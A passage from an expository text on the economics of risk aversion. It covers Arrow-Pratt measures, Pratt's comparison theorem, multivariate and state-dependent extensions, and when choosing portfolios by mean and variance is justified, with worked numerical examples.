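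Arrow proposed that absolute risk aversion, A, falls as wealth rises, because otherwise people would hold fewer ducats in risky assets as they grew richer, as quadratic utility implies. He also proposed that relative risk aversion rises with wealth. In support, he showed that if utility is bounded above, relative risk aversion cannot converge to a value below 1 as wealth grows without limit, and that if utility is bounded below, it cannot converge to a value above 1 as wealth shrinks to zero. Logarithmic utility is the boundary case, with a relative risk aversion of 1 everywhere and no bound in either direction. The argument covers only extreme wealth and poverty, not the range in between, where most people make their decisions.

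### From small risks to large ones

The formula compares two people only for small risks. Under Pratt's main theorem, which covers risks of any size, one person's A is at least as high as another's at every level of wealth if and only if that person's premium is at least as high for every risk.

Let u₁ and u₂ be the two utility functions. Since both are increasing, one can write u₁ as a function of u₂, so that u₁(w) = k(u₂(w)) for some increasing k. Differentiating twice and dividing gives

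A₁(w) = A₂(w) − u₂′(w)·k″/k′

where k′ and k″ take their values at u₂(w). The slopes u₂′ and k′ are positive. So A₁ is at least A₂ everywhere exactly when k″ is never positive, which means that k is concave. The more risk-averse person's utility function is the other's with an additional bend.

Jensen's inequality then gives the premiums. For a risk Y with zero mean,

u₁(w − π₁) = E[k(u₂(w − Y))] ≤ k(E[u₂(w − Y)]) = k(u₂(w − π₂)) = u₁(w − π₂)

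Because u₁ is increasing, π₁ is at least π₂. The same argument works for a risk with a different mean if w − E[Y] replaces w on the two outer sides.

For the converse, suppose that A₁ is below A₂ at some level of wealth. If both are continuous, A₁ is lower throughout a small interval around that level. By the same argument with the two people exchanged, the first person pays less to avoid any risk that keeps wealth inside the interval.

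The logarithm and the square root illustrate the theorem, because ln(w) = 2 ln(√w) and the function 2 ln(t) is concave. A person with logarithmic utility will therefore pay more to avoid any given risk than a person with square-root utility. Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, lists another equivalent condition. When two risk-averse people divide their money between a safe and a risky asset, the one with the higher A never puts more into the risky asset.

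The theorem also applies to one person at two levels of wealth. If someone has the utility function u(w), the same person with 1,000 more ducats can be treated as a second person with the utility function u(w + 1,000). If A falls with wealth, the poorer of the two has the higher A at every w, and so pays more to avoid any given risk. Bernoulli's Petersburg merchants behave this way, since the poorer ones buy insurance that the richer ones refuse.

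### Knowing A everywhere and knowing it at one point

The function A contains everything about u that affects choice. Because −A(w) is the derivative of ln(u′(w)), integrating it once from some starting level w₀ recovers the slope:

u′(w) = u′(w₀) · exp(−∫ A(s) ds), with the integral running from w₀ to w

Integrating again recovers u, up to two constants that set the scale and starting level of utility and don't affect any decision. If A is a constant c, u is exponential utility, −exp(−cw). If A is η/w, u is a power function, or the logarithm when η is 1. Someone who knew a person's premiums for tiny risks at every level of wealth could therefore calculate their premium for a large risk, such as a shipwreck.

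Two people with the same A at one level of wealth agree about small risks but can disagree about larger ones. Suppose that each has 100,000 ducats, and that one has logarithmic utility and the other has exponential utility with A equal to 0.00001 at every level of wealth. Their values of A are equal at 100,000 ducats, so the formula gives them identical premiums.

| Risk (ducats) | Formula | Logarithmic utility | Exponential utility |
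|---|---|---|---|
| Fair toss for 10,000 | 500 | 501 | 499 |
| Fair toss for 50,000 | 12,500 | 13,397 | 12,011 |
| One chance in ten of losing 90,000, otherwise gain 10,000 | 4,500 | 13,453 | 5,856 |
| One chance in ten of gaining 90,000, otherwise lose 10,000 | 4,500 | 3,017 | 3,470 |

The person with logarithmic utility fears large losses more than the other does, because their A rises steeply as wealth falls. Above 100,000 ducats, this person has the lower A and so pays less than the other to avoid the last risk. Neither is more risk averse than the other in Pratt's sense.

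Pratt's theorem holds on any interval that contains all the possible outcomes, so comparing two merchants who might lose a cargo requires knowing A at every level of wealth between what they would have if the ship sank and what they would have if it arrived safely. For the merchant with 5,043 rubles besides his cargo, A is about three times as high at one end of this range as at the other. The formula uses A only at his average wealth, which is why it gave only about half the true premium.

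Pratt's condition is also stronger than some comparisons need. Gollier and Kimball (2018), in *Toward a Systematic Approach to the Economic Effects of Risk*, found that when initial wealth is known, several consequences of greater risk aversion depend on different mathematical properties. To compare only whether one person declines every risk that another declines, with both at their present wealth, we can rescale their loss functions to have the same slope at zero. It is then enough that the first person's curve is nowhere below the second's, because the first person's expected loss from any risk is at least as high. The first person's curve may still bend less than the second's at some distant level of wealth, which Pratt's condition forbids.

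Estimating A from real choices brings back the problem of scale. People do not always choose the same option twice, so economists usually add random noise to the model. In the common logit model, the chance of choosing an option depends on the difference in expected utility between the options, which depends on the units of u. Suppose people choose between a sure 100 ducats and a fair toss for nothing or 200. Their utility functions are exponential with a slope of 1 at zero, and wealth is measured in hundreds of ducats. A person with an A of 1 picks the toss about 45% of the time. A person with an A of 5 picks it about 48% of the time, because the strongly curved utility function is nearly flat over these amounts and the noise matters more.

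Economists call it a reversal when the more risk-averse person takes the riskier option more often than the less risk-averse person does. In *Risk Aversion Reversals*, Sung and Wincelberg (2026) studied a broad class of noise models that includes logit. In that class, two utility functions lead to reversals under every specification of the noise exactly when the ratio of their curvatures is unbounded, as it is for exponential and power functions. The comparison theorem for premiums therefore does not carry over to how often a person takes a gamble.

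### When wealth is already uncertain

Pratt's theorem compares people who can get rid of all their risk, but most insurance covers one risk and leaves others in place. Ross (1981), in *Some Stronger Measures of Risk Aversion in the Small and the Large*, argued that the Arrow-Pratt measures are generally too weak to compare people when some risk remains.

Suppose that two people will each have either 100 or 400 ducats, with equal chance. If they end up with 400, they also face a fair toss for 10 ducats. Both have exponential utility, one with A = 0.02 and the other with A = 0.01. If they were certain to have 400 ducats, the first would pay about 1 ducat to avoid the toss and the second about 0.5. But they have to pay before they know whether they will have 100 or 400, so the first would pay only 0.0025 ducats and the second 0.024.

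Each person pays the premium whether rich or poor, but the insurance helps only when they are rich. To the more risk-averse person, a ducat is worth about 400 times as much when poor as when rich. For the less risk-averse person, the ratio is about 20. Higher risk aversion therefore increases the utility lost by paying the premium more than it increases the utility gained from the cover.

Ross proposed a stronger ordering. One person is strongly more risk averse than another if some number λ satisfies

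u₁″(x)/u₂″(x) ≥ λ ≥ u₁′(y)/u₂′(y) for all wealth levels x and y

In Pratt's comparison x and y are the same level of wealth, so Ross's condition implies Pratt's. Jargalsaikhan shows that Ross's condition holds exactly when u₁ = λu₂ + G, where G is a decreasing concave function. Adding zero-mean noise to uncertain wealth lowers the average of G because G is concave, and paying a premium raises it because G is decreasing. Both effects make the first person willing to pay more than the second to avoid the noise. Ross's condition is also necessary, because without it the first person pays less for some combination of uncertain wealth and noise.

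The ordering is so restrictive that it is useful only over limited ranges of wealth. If the second person's marginal utility tends to zero as wealth grows, as it does for logarithmic and exponential utility, then adding any G that falls will eventually make u₁ fall too. No one who always prefers more money can then be strongly more risk averse than that person over an unlimited range of wealth, unless the two have the same preferences.

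If the uncertainty in wealth is independent of the risk to be insured, a milder assumption is enough. The person then behaves as if A were an average of its values at the possible levels of wealth, weighted by probability and marginal utility. This weighting can still reverse a comparison between two people. Jargalsaikhan gives the example of u₁(w) = w − w²/2 and u₂(w) = w − w¹¹/22, for wealth between 0 and 1. The first function has the higher A at every level, but when wealth is either 0.01 or 0.99 with equal chance, the average A is 2.0 for the first and 2.95 for the second. The first person's A is 100 at 0.99, but their marginal utility there is so low that this value gets a weight of only 1%.

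Richard Kihlstrom, David Romer and Steven Williams proved that such reversals cannot happen if A never rises with wealth for at least one of the two people. In the example, it rises for both. Arrow's hypothesis of falling risk aversion therefore also ensures that Pratt's comparison holds when people carry other, independent risks.

### Several goods, assets or states

When a risk has several components, Gouriéroux and Lee describe risk aversion as a matrix directly linked to the Hessian at zero. The Hessian itself has the same defect as u″, since doubling u doubles every entry. Duncan (1977), in *A Matrix Measure of Multivariate Local Risk Aversion*, divided each row by the corresponding marginal utility:

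Rᵢⱼ = −uᵢⱼ/uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the marginal utility of good i, and uᵢⱼ is the second derivative of utility with respect to goods i and j. In terms of losses, Rᵢⱼ is vᵢⱼ/vᵢ at zero. If only good i is at risk, the formula uses only the diagonal entry Rᵢᵢ, which is the ordinary Arrow-Pratt measure for that good.

With several goods the premium is a list of amounts, and many lists are equally acceptable. The Taylor expansion fixes only their total value:

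Σᵢ vᵢπᵢ ≈ ½ tr(HΣ)

Duncan's matrix gives one natural solution, in which the premium in good i is half the sum of RᵢⱼΣᵢⱼ over j. For the person with v = exp(y₁ + 0.5y₂) − 1, both rows of R are (1, 0.5). With variances of 0.01 and 0.04 and a covariance of 0.01, the premium is 0.0075 units of the first good and 0.015 of the second. A unit of the second good is worth half a unit of the first, so the total premium is worth 0.015 units of the first good, which is also the approximate expected loss. The person would be just as willing to lose 0.015 units of the first good alone.

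R is diagonal exactly when utility is a sum of separate functions, one for each good. Covariances then do not affect the premium, as for the person with v = exp(y₁) + exp(y₂) − 2.

Pratt's extension from small risks to large ones has a counterpart for several goods. Karni (1979), in *On Multivariate Risk Aversion*, used a matrix measure to state when one person requires a higher premium than another for every small risk. That person requires a higher premium for all risks exactly when these local conditions hold over the entire domain.

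Everyone prefers more money to less, but people rank bundles of goods differently. Suppose two people can have wine for certain or a gamble that yields either wine or bread. The one who prefers wine takes the certain wine, and the one who prefers bread takes the gamble. Their different tastes explain these choices, whatever their attitudes to risk. Richard Kihlstrom and Leonard Mirman therefore compared risk aversion only between people who rank all sure bundles in the same way.

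For a portfolio, the matrix contains very little information about the person. Let a be the list of amounts invested in each asset and Y the list of losses per ducat invested, so that the total loss is a′Y and the harm is f(a′Y) for some function f of one variable. Differentiating twice gives

H = f″(0)·aa′

The matrix A·aa′ has rank one because every column is a multiple of a. As Gouriéroux and Lee point out, it combines the effect of the allocation, a, with a single number for risk aversion, A. The approximate premium is ½A·a′Σa, half of A times the variance of the portfolio's loss. The investor is therefore indifferent to losses on individual assets that sum to zero across the portfolio, however large they are, while an investor with a full-rank matrix would not be.

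The components can also be amounts of money in different states of the world, such as war and peace. The decision theorist Robert Nau generalised the Arrow-Pratt measure to this setting using risk-neutral probabilities, which weight each state by its probability and by the value of a ducat there. Write qⱼ for the risk-neutral probability of state j, wⱼ for wealth in that state and zⱼ for the loss in it. If the losses average zero under these probabilities and the person maximises expected utility, the premium is approximately

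π ≈ ½ Σⱼ qⱼA(wⱼ)zⱼ²

In the example of the two people with 100 or 400 ducats, the risk-neutral probability of being rich is 0.25% for the more risk-averse person and 4.7% for the other. With a squared loss of 100 in the rich state, the formula gives premiums of 0.0025 and 0.024 ducats.

### Does the curvature describe risk or money?

On Bernoulli's interpretation, people are averse to risk because extra money is worth less to them the more they have, and A measures how fast that value falls. Friedman and Savage warned against this interpretation in 1952. For them, u only represented choices between risks. In 1987 the economist Menahem Yaari objected that expected utility ties risk aversion to the diminishing marginal utility of money, although the two are "horses of different colors". His own theory separates them by giving up expected utility.

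Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue in *What's in a u?* that expected utility does not tie risk aversion to the diminishing marginal value of money. They imagine a second good that a person can trade for money without any risk, and define the value f(m) of an amount of money m as the quantity of that good the person values as much as m. They also require that owning more of the second good does not change the person's preferences between monetary gambles.

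These conditions imply that u(m) = g(f(m)), where g is linear or exponential. The reason is that adding a quantity of the yardstick shifts the argument of g without changing any choice between gambles, and only functions with constant absolute risk aversion allow this. If α is that constant, the Arrow-Pratt measure splits into two parts:

A(m) = α·f′(m) + A_f(m), where A_f(m) = −f″(m)/f′(m)

The term A_f(m) describes how fast the value of money falls, and α describes the attitude to "pure risk". The table shows some combinations of the two for a person with 100,000 ducats.

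| Value of money, f(m) | α | Utility function, up to scale | A at 100,000 ducats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln(m) | 0 | ln(m) | 0.00001 |
| m | 0.00001 | −exp(−m/100,000) | 0.00001 |
| ln(m) | 1 | −1/m | 0.00002 |
| ln(m) | −1 | m | 0 |
| m | 0 | m | 0 |

The people in the top two rows pay the same premium for a small risk, but for different reasons. One pays only because each additional ducat is worth less than the last, and the other only because of a dislike of risk itself. Their premiums for large risks would differ. The people in the last two rows have the same utility function, so no choice between monetary gambles can distinguish them. One values every ducat equally and is indifferent to risk, while the other values each additional ducat less but enjoys risk just enough to compensate.

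Alaoui and Penta prove that their framework allows exactly the same utility functions as the ordinary theory. Splitting A therefore requires other evidence, such as how people trade money against a suitable good, or assumptions about the form of f. They acknowledge that someone who finds the value of sure money meaningless could dismiss the exercise. Doing so would not affect the analysis of what a person would pay to avoid a monetary risk, since the premium depends only on A.

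The distinction matters when someone uses choices about money to predict choices about another good. In Alaoui and Penta's theory, a person can have the same attitude to pure risk, α, for both, but f describes the value of whichever good is at stake. Measured risk aversion can therefore differ widely between the two. A firm that values every ducat of profit equally, so that f(m) = m, can also be risk averse in this theory, whereas under Bernoulli's interpretation it should be risk neutral.

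## When does the expansion justify choosing by mean and variance?

A person's premium for a small risk is about half their absolute risk aversion, A, times the variance. Someone choosing among several small risks can therefore subtract this premium from each expected gain and take the option with the highest score:

score = expected gain − ½A × variance

This is the mean-variance rule. Portfolio theory uses gains rather than losses, which reverses the sign of the mean and leaves the variance unchanged. Investors also apply the rule to large risks, which the expansion alone does not justify.

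### How the rule selects a portfolio

Constantinides and Malliaris trace the idea of choosing by mean and variance to Jacob Marschak, who in 1938 drew indifference curves for investments over the two. Harry Markowitz turned it into a method in a 1952 article and a 1959 book. He looked for the portfolio with the lowest variance at each average return. These portfolios form the efficient set, and investors pick from it according to their tolerance for risk. Tobin (1958), in *Liquidity Preference as Behavior Towards Risk*, added a safe asset and found that investors with the same beliefs hold risky assets in the same proportions. Their risk aversion determines only how much money they put into that mix.

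The algebra is short. Let μ be the list of average returns in excess of the safe asset, Σ their covariance matrix and x the shares of wealth in each risky asset. With relative risk aversion ρ, the score per ducat of wealth is x′μ − ½ρx′Σx. Setting its derivative to zero gives ρΣx = μ, so

x = (1/ρ)Σ⁻¹μ

Suppose that stocks have an excess return of 4% and a standard deviation of 20%, that bonds have 2% and 10%, and that the two are uncorrelated. An investor with ρ = 4 then puts 25% of wealth into stocks, 50% into bonds and the rest into the safe asset. An investor with ρ = 2 puts 50% into stocks and 100% into bonds, borrowing the extra 50%. Both hold twice as much in bonds as in stocks.

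In *Arbitrage, State Prices and Portfolio Theory*, Dybvig and Ross (2003) interpret the condition ρΣx = μ to mean that each asset's excess return must be proportional to what the asset adds to the variance of the whole portfolio. A very volatile asset can therefore be worth holding at a low return if it tends to rise when the others fall. The capital asset pricing model, which companies and investment managers use to value assets, applies the same condition to the market as a whole.

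Economists have defended the mean-variance rule by assuming quadratic utility, by assuming normal or elliptical returns, and by treating the rule as an approximation for any smooth utility function. The first two defenses are exact but need strong assumptions. The approximation needs much weaker assumptions about people's preferences, but it holds only for small risks.

### Quadratic utility

For the utility function u(x) = 2ax − x², expected utility is

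E[u(X)] = 2am − m² − σ²

where m is the mean of final wealth X and σ² its variance. This is exact for every distribution with a finite variance, a property that only quadratic utility has.

Quadratic utility peaks at x = a, and beyond that point more money makes the person worse off. Below the peak, absolute risk aversion A is 1/(a − x), so it rises with wealth, contrary to Arrow's hypothesis. If a is 200 ducats, A is 0.01 for a person with 100 ducats. If that person's wealth rises to 150, A doubles to 0.02 and they would put about half as many ducats into a risky asset. McCulloch (2008), in *Mean-Scale Indifference Curves*, considers rising risk aversion a more serious fault than the peak, since an investor may be able to ignore the peak if nearly all outcomes lie below it.

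Quadratic utility can be used consistently only if no option has a possible outcome above the peak. Johnstone and Lindley (2013) point out in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* that textbooks often require only that the mean lie below the peak, which is not enough. For example, a coin toss between 100 and 280 ducats has a mean of 190, below a peak of 200, but a person with this utility would prefer a toss between 100 and 220.

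### Normal and elliptical returns

If final wealth is normal and utility is exponential, expected utility is −exp(−A(m − ½Aσ²)). Ranking options by expected utility is then the same as ranking them by m − ½Aσ², so the mean-variance rule is exact for risks of any size.

Other utility functions need a weaker version of the argument. Suppose that every option has the form m + σZ, where Z has the same distribution throughout. Statisticians call such a set a location-scale family. McCulloch sets out three results that Tobin proved for a risk-averse person choosing from one:

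- Expected utility rises with m.
- Expected utility falls with σ.
- As σ grows, each further unit needs a larger increase in m to compensate for it.

The best portfolio is therefore in Markowitz's efficient set, whatever the utility function. Maximizing m − ½Aσ² may still lead to the wrong portfolio in that set.

Markov (2025), in *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach*, gives a formula that shows the difference. For exponential utility and returns with a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal, the best portfolio contains the assets in the usual proportions, but the investor multiplies every holding by

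(√(1 + 2q) − 1)/q, where q = μ′Σ⁻¹μ

The number q is the square of the best available Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's average excess return divided by its standard deviation. The factor is 0.985 at q = 0.03 and 0.73 at q = 1. At q = 1, an investor who used the ordinary formula would therefore take more than a third too much risk.

Tobin's results do not extend to every family with two parameters. Feldstein (1969), in *Mean-Variance Analysis in the Theory of Liquidity Preference and Portfolio Selection*, used logarithmic utility and lognormal wealth as a counterexample. In that case

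E[ln X] = ln(m) − ½ ln(1 + σ²/m²)

For an option to remain as good as a sure 100 ducats, its mean must rise as σ rises. Each further ducat of σ requires a larger increase in the mean than the one before until σ reaches about 87 ducats, and a smaller increase after that. An investor with such preferences might choose an extreme portfolio where Tobin's theory predicts a mixture.

A portfolio's return can also have a different type of distribution from the returns of its assets. In 1967 Samuelson pointed out that a weighted sum of uniformly distributed returns is not uniform, and that the best portfolio of such assets need not be in the efficient set. Jointly elliptical returns avoid this problem because every portfolio of them is elliptical with the same shape. But most assets cannot lose more than their price, while a normal return can fall without limit. Normally distributed wealth therefore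 has some chance of being negative, which makes expected logarithmic utility minus infinity.

Choosing at random between two normal assets also gives a payoff that is not normal. The economists John Chipman and David Baron answered that a risk-averse investor would never want such a lottery, because by Jensen's inequality it is better to hold both assets in proportion to their probabilities in the lottery. Their answer does not apply when the randomness is part of the asset itself. A company awaiting the verdict in a large lawsuit has one distribution of profits if it wins and another if it loses, and its shareholders cannot buy the two distributions separately.

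Even when all returns are normal, an investor cannot draw just any indifference curves. Chipman showed that a function V(σ, m) can be the expected utility of some person only if

(1/σ) ∂V/∂σ = ∂²V/∂m²

The function −exp(−A(m − ½Aσ²)) satisfies this equation. No increasing function of m − kσ with k > 0 does, so an expected-utility maximiser cannot rank normal returns by the mean minus a fixed positive multiple of the standard deviation.

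### A free ticket that the rule rejects

A free lottery ticket that pays 10 ducats with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has mean 1 and variance 9. For someone with A = 1, the ticket scores 1 − 4.5 = −3.5 and doing nothing scores 0, so a person who follows the rule refuses the ticket. Yet everyone who prefers more money to less wants it, because it sometimes gains and never loses. Dybvig and Ross call such an opportunity an arbitrage. A person with exponential utility and A = 1 would value the ticket at about 0.105 ducats.

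The size of the prize causes the error. For a prize of b ducats, the score is 0.1b − 0.045b², which is positive for any prize below 2.22 ducats and highest at 1.11. Someone who follows the rule would therefore accept a ticket that pays 1 ducat but reject one that pays 10 with the same probability.

The mean-variance rule accepts any gift whose largest possible payoff is small enough. If a gift never pays more than b, its variance is at most b times its mean, so its score is at least (1 − ½Ab) times the mean, which is positive whenever b is below 2/A. For a person with logarithmic utility, 2/A is twice their wealth. Someone with 100,000 ducats who follows the rule would therefore accept every gift that pays at most 200,000. They would refuse a free one-in-ten chance of 250,000, which scores −3,125, even though under their utility function that chance is worth as much as a certain 13,346 ducats.

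### Borch's objection and the replies

In *A Note on Uncertainty and Indifference Curves* (1969), the Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch made the stronger claim that indifference curves over mean and variance cannot exist. Johnstone and Lindley illustrate his argument with two lottery tickets, one that pays 25 or −5 with equal chance and another that pays 45 or −5.

| | Pays 25 or −5 | Pays 45 or −5 |
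|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 20 |
| Variance | 225 | 625 |
| Score with A = 0.05 | 4.375 | 4.375 |

The scores are equal, yet the second ticket is never worse and is better half the time. Borch showed how to construct such a pair from any two combinations of mean and standard deviation that differ in both. The straight line through the two points is extended to a standard deviation of zero, and the mean there (−5 in this example) becomes the outcome that the tickets share. The means and variances then determine the remaining outcomes and the probabilities.

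Borch concluded that mean-variance analysis "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice". Baron replied in 1977 that Borch's examples only expose the known fault of quadratic utility. A person with quadratic utility is indifferent between the two tickets when utility peaks at 35 ducats. The prizes of 25 and 45 ducats then have equal utility because they are equally far from the peak, and the larger prize is beyond it. Excluding payoffs above the peak removes the counterexample. Like Baron, Johnstone and Lindley consider Borch's conclusion too strong, but they agree with Borch that nobody can sensibly be indifferent between all pairs of risks with two given means and variances.

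As a practical remedy, Haim Levy and Marshall Sarnat proposed in 1969 to discard every option that another option dominates to the first order, and only then compare means and variances. Bigman (1995), in *Approximation methods for ranking risky investment alternatives*, also requires this check before using his own criteria. Screening prevents the rule from choosing a dominated option, but the rule can still err. Suppose that the person with 100,000 ducats must choose between the one-in-ten chance of 250,000 and a sure gain of 1 ducat. Neither option dominates the other, so both pass the screen, and the rule still favours the single ducat.

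Tobin challenged his critics, including Borch and Feldstein, to produce a more general theory that could still predict behaviour, and Rothschild and Stiglitz took up the challenge. Samuelson had already supplied part of such a theory in 1967. He proved that every risk-averse investor does best to divide money equally among investments with independent and identical distributions, provided that their variance is finite. If the investments are independent and have equal means but different distributions, the best portfolio includes all of them. These proofs do not assume that only mean and variance matter, but they give much less guidance on how much of each investment to hold when the means differ, which is what investors use the mean-variance formula to decide.

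### Samuelson's scaling

Anyone who defends mean-variance choice as an approximation must explain why a rule for tiny risks should determine a whole portfolio. Letting the risks shrink is not enough. Suppose the excess return on an asset is t times a fixed random amount, and let t tend to zero. The mean outweighs the variance in the limit, as it does for any risk that is scaled down, so an investor who can borrow freely holds 1/t times as much of the asset. This leaves the final gamble unchanged, so the approximation is no better.

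Samuelson (1970), in *The Fundamental Approximation Theorem of Portfolio Analysis*, let the mean shrink faster. Write the excess returns as t²a + tZ, where a is a fixed list of numbers and Z has zero mean and covariance matrix Σ. An investor who starts with wealth w and holds the shares x has, when the safe return is zero, an expected utility of

u(w) + t²[w·u′(w)·x′a + ½w²·u″(w)·x′Σx] + terms of order t³

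The mean and the variance now enter at the same order, t², and the rest of the distribution enters only at higher orders. Dividing the bracket by w·u′(w) gives x′a − ½ρx′Σx, the mean-variance score. As t tends to zero, the best portfolio therefore tends to (1/ρ)Σ⁻¹a. The theorem covers any smooth, concave utility function whose expected utility behaves well enough for the expansion to hold.

An investor with logarithmic utility can buy an asset that gains 40% or loses 20% with equal chance, and the safe return is zero. If the asset's return has mean m and standard deviation s, the best share of wealth to invest in it is m/(s² − m²), while the mean-variance rule gives m/s².

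| Mean | Standard deviation | Best share | Share under the rule | Best ÷ rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 125% | 111% | 1.125 |
| *Halving both outcomes* | | | | |
| 5% | 15% | 250% | 222% | 1.125 |
| 2.5% | 7.5% | 500% | 444% | 1.125 |
| *Halving the deviation and quartering the mean* | | | | |
| 2.5% | 15% | 114% | 111% | 1.029 |
| 0.625% | 7.5% | 112% | 111% | 1.007 |

Samuelson's scaling fits prices that move continuously, because their average change and variance are both proportional to the length of the period. An asset with an annual excess return of 6% and a standard deviation of 20% has a monthly excess return of about 0.5% and a standard deviation of about 5.8%, so the ratio of mean to variance is the same. Shortening the time between trades therefore shrinks returns as the theorem requires, unless prices jump. By contrast, the free ticket's mean and standard deviation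 both shrink in proportion to the prize, so no sequence of smaller tickets with the same odds has the required form.

### Tests on market returns

In 1979, Haim Levy and Markowitz tested how well the rule works for the returns that investors face, which a limit theorem does not establish. For each of 149 mutual funds, they calculated the average utility of its annual returns, then estimated that average from the fund's mean and variance alone, using a second-order expansion around the mean. For logarithmic utility, the correlation between the two figures across funds was 0.997, so the rankings were almost identical. For 97 individual stocks, whose returns vary far more than those of diversified funds, the correlation was about 0.88.

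The approximation did much worse for a very risk-averse investor with the utility function −exp(−10(1 + R)), where R is the return. The correlation across funds fell below one half. Such an investor has odd preferences, however, and would rather have a sure 10% gain than a gamble with a 50% chance of breaking even and a 50% chance of any gain, however large.

Ranking funds correctly is easier than finding the best portfolio, so in 1984 Yoram Kroll, Levy and Markowitz compared portfolios, using annual returns on a sample of US stocks. For each utility function, they searched the efficient set for its best member and searched all portfolios for the true optimum. Because utility has no natural scale, they measured how much each of the two improved on a naive portfolio and took the ratio of the gains. The best efficient portfolio achieved nearly the maximum gain, even when investors could borrow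 up to half their wealth, but an investor still needs the full distribution of returns to find that portfolio.

Whelan (2026), in *Expected Utility Maximization and the Optimal Portfolio of Risky Assets*, tests a formula that needs no search. Most derivations expand utility around expected wealth, which depends on the portfolio, so the curvature in the formula changes with the choice it is supposed to determine. Whelan expands around the wealth that the investor would have from the safe asset alone. In this expansion the average squared excess return, Σ + μμ′, replaces the covariance matrix. The solution is

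x = R_f/(ρ(1 + S²)) × Σ⁻¹μ

where R_f is one plus the safe rate and S is the highest available Sharpe ratio. The proportions of the risky assets are the same as before, and only the total amount changes.

The factor 1/(1 + S²) is exact for quadratic utility. For other utility functions, the terms that Whelan drops are as large as this correction. With exponential utility and normal returns, the exact solution doesn't contain the factor. For the example investor with logarithmic utility, the best share is 125%, while the ordinary rule gives 111% and Whelan's formula gives 100%. The difference hardly matters at short horizons, because S² is about 0.03 in his monthly data.

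Those data cover the 1,196 months from July 1926 to February 2026. One set contains US stocks and long-term government bonds, and the other contains ten US industry portfolios. Whelan assumes constant relative risk aversion of 1, 2, 3 or 5. The table gives the share of the attainable gain in utility that his formula captures, where the gain is measured against a portfolio of the same total size split equally among the assets.

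| Relative risk aversion | Stocks and bonds | Ten industries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.1% | Undefined |
| 2 | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 99.1% |

The missing entry matters because Whelan's claim of at least 95% excludes the case in which his formula fails completely. With logarithmic utility and ten industries, the formula gives a risky position of more than four times the investor's wealth, which would have bankrupted the investor in at least one month of the sample. A quadratic cannot represent utility that falls to minus infinity at zero wealth.

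Whelan also calculates the means and covariances from the same century of returns he uses to evaluate the portfolios, whereas real investors have to estimate them beforehand. Markov shows how an investor with exponential utility should allow for this. If returns are normal and the investor's uncertainty about the means is normal with covariance matrix Σ₀, the investor should replace Σ with Σ + Σ₀ in the formula, which reduces the holdings of assets whose mean return is least certain.

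Neither mutual funds nor broad industry portfolios have very lopsided returns. Walter Hlawitschka extended the tests to portfolios of call options in 1994 and found that a two-term approximation still ranked them well. But it is easy to construct option portfolios for which the mean-variance rule fails. Suppose an investor sells insurance against a market crash, which earns 2% of wealth with probability 0.98 and loses 50% with probability 0.02. For a relative risk aversion of 3, the mean-variance score is +0.2% of wealth, so an investor following the rule would make the trade, but the true certainty equivalent is a loss of 1.1%. A test on past returns can miss this error if the sample contains no crash.

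### Rules that respect dominance

The rule rejects the free ticket because variance counts unexpected gains as risk. Markowitz devoted a chapter of *Portfolio Selection* to the semi-variance, which averages only the squared shortfalls below the mean. Replacing variance with semi-variance can still lead the rule to reject the ticket. If the ticket pays 20 ducats, its mean is 2 and its semi-variance is 3.6, so the mean minus the semi-variance is negative.

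Ogryczak and Ruszczyński proved that ranking options by the mean minus λ times either of two risk measures, with λ between 0 and 1, never puts a dominated option above the one that dominates it. The first measure is the absolute semideviation, δ, the average amount by which a payoff falls short of its mean, counting zero when it is above. The second is the standard semideviation, the square root of the semi-variance. Both are in the same units as money.

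The proof for the absolute semideviation uses the average shortfall below a target t, which is E[max(t − X, 0)]. This function of t never rises faster than t itself. Suppose that X dominates Y to the second order. Then the average shortfall of X is no higher than that of Y at any target, and its mean m_X is at least m_Y. It follows that

δ_X ≤ E[max(m_X − Y, 0)] ≤ δ_Y + (m_X − m_Y)

Rearranging gives m_X − δ_X ≥ m_Y − δ_Y. For any weight between 0 and 1, the corresponding inequality is a weighted average of this one and m_X ≥ m_Y, so the ranking holds for those weights too. For the ticket that pays 10 ducats, the mean less the absolute semideviation is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and no gift can have a negative score.

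Replacing variance with semideviation gives up the link to the expansion. Halving a risk halves its semideviation, but it cuts the risk premium of someone with a smooth utility function to about a quarter. With one risky asset and a safe one, the score rises or falls in proportion to the amount invested. An investor therefore buys none of the risky asset or borrows as much as possible to buy it, unless some other constraint applies. Mean-variance investors choose a moderate amount because variance grows with the square of the holding.

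Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci, Aldo Rustichini and Marco Taboga found a repair in 2009 that keeps the square. Their monotone mean-variance preferences are easiest to understand by rewriting the ordinary score as

m − ½Aσ² = max over a of { a + E[φ(X − a)] }, where φ(z) = z − ½Az²

The maximum occurs where a equals the mean, which minimizes the average of (X − a)². The function φ is quadratic, peaks at z = 1/A and falls beyond it, so the ordinary rule has the same fault as quadratic utility. Holding φ constant at its peak value, 1/(2A), for every z above 1/A fixes this. The new φ never falls and is still concave, so if X dominates Y to the second order, E[φ(X − a)] is at least E[φ(Y − a)] for every a. The maximum is therefore at least as high for X as for Y.

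For the ticket that pays 10 ducats and A = 1, the new score is 0.056. This equals the old score of a ticket that pays 1.11 ducats, the prize that scored highest under the old rule. The new score is what a follower of the old rule could achieve if they were free to throw away part of any payoff. A ticket that pays 1,000 ducats has the same new score as one that pays 10, so a larger prize never lowers the score under the repaired rule, but here it doesn't raise it either.

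The two rules agree whenever no payoff exceeds the mean by more than 1/A. This is true of all sufficiently small risks, so monotone mean-variance preferences have the same second-order approximation as the utility function used to calculate A. For an investor with a relative risk aversion of 3, the rules differ only if the portfolio can beat its average return by more than a third of wealth. Options and lottery tickets often have payoffs that far above their average, while a broad portfolio bought without borrowed money almost never does so well in a month.

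## What do the third- and fourth-order terms add for lopsided and fat-tailed risks?

Risk A is a one-in-ten chance of losing 3 ducats, with a gain of a third of a ducat otherwise. Risk B is a fair coin toss to win or lose 1 ducat. Both have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, so for a person with the loss function v(y) = exp(y) − 1, the second-order approximation gives an expected loss of 0.5 for each. The exact expected losses are 1.653 for A and 0.543 for B.

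Nothing forces the expansion to stop at the second order. For a zero-mean risk and a smooth v, two more Taylor terms give

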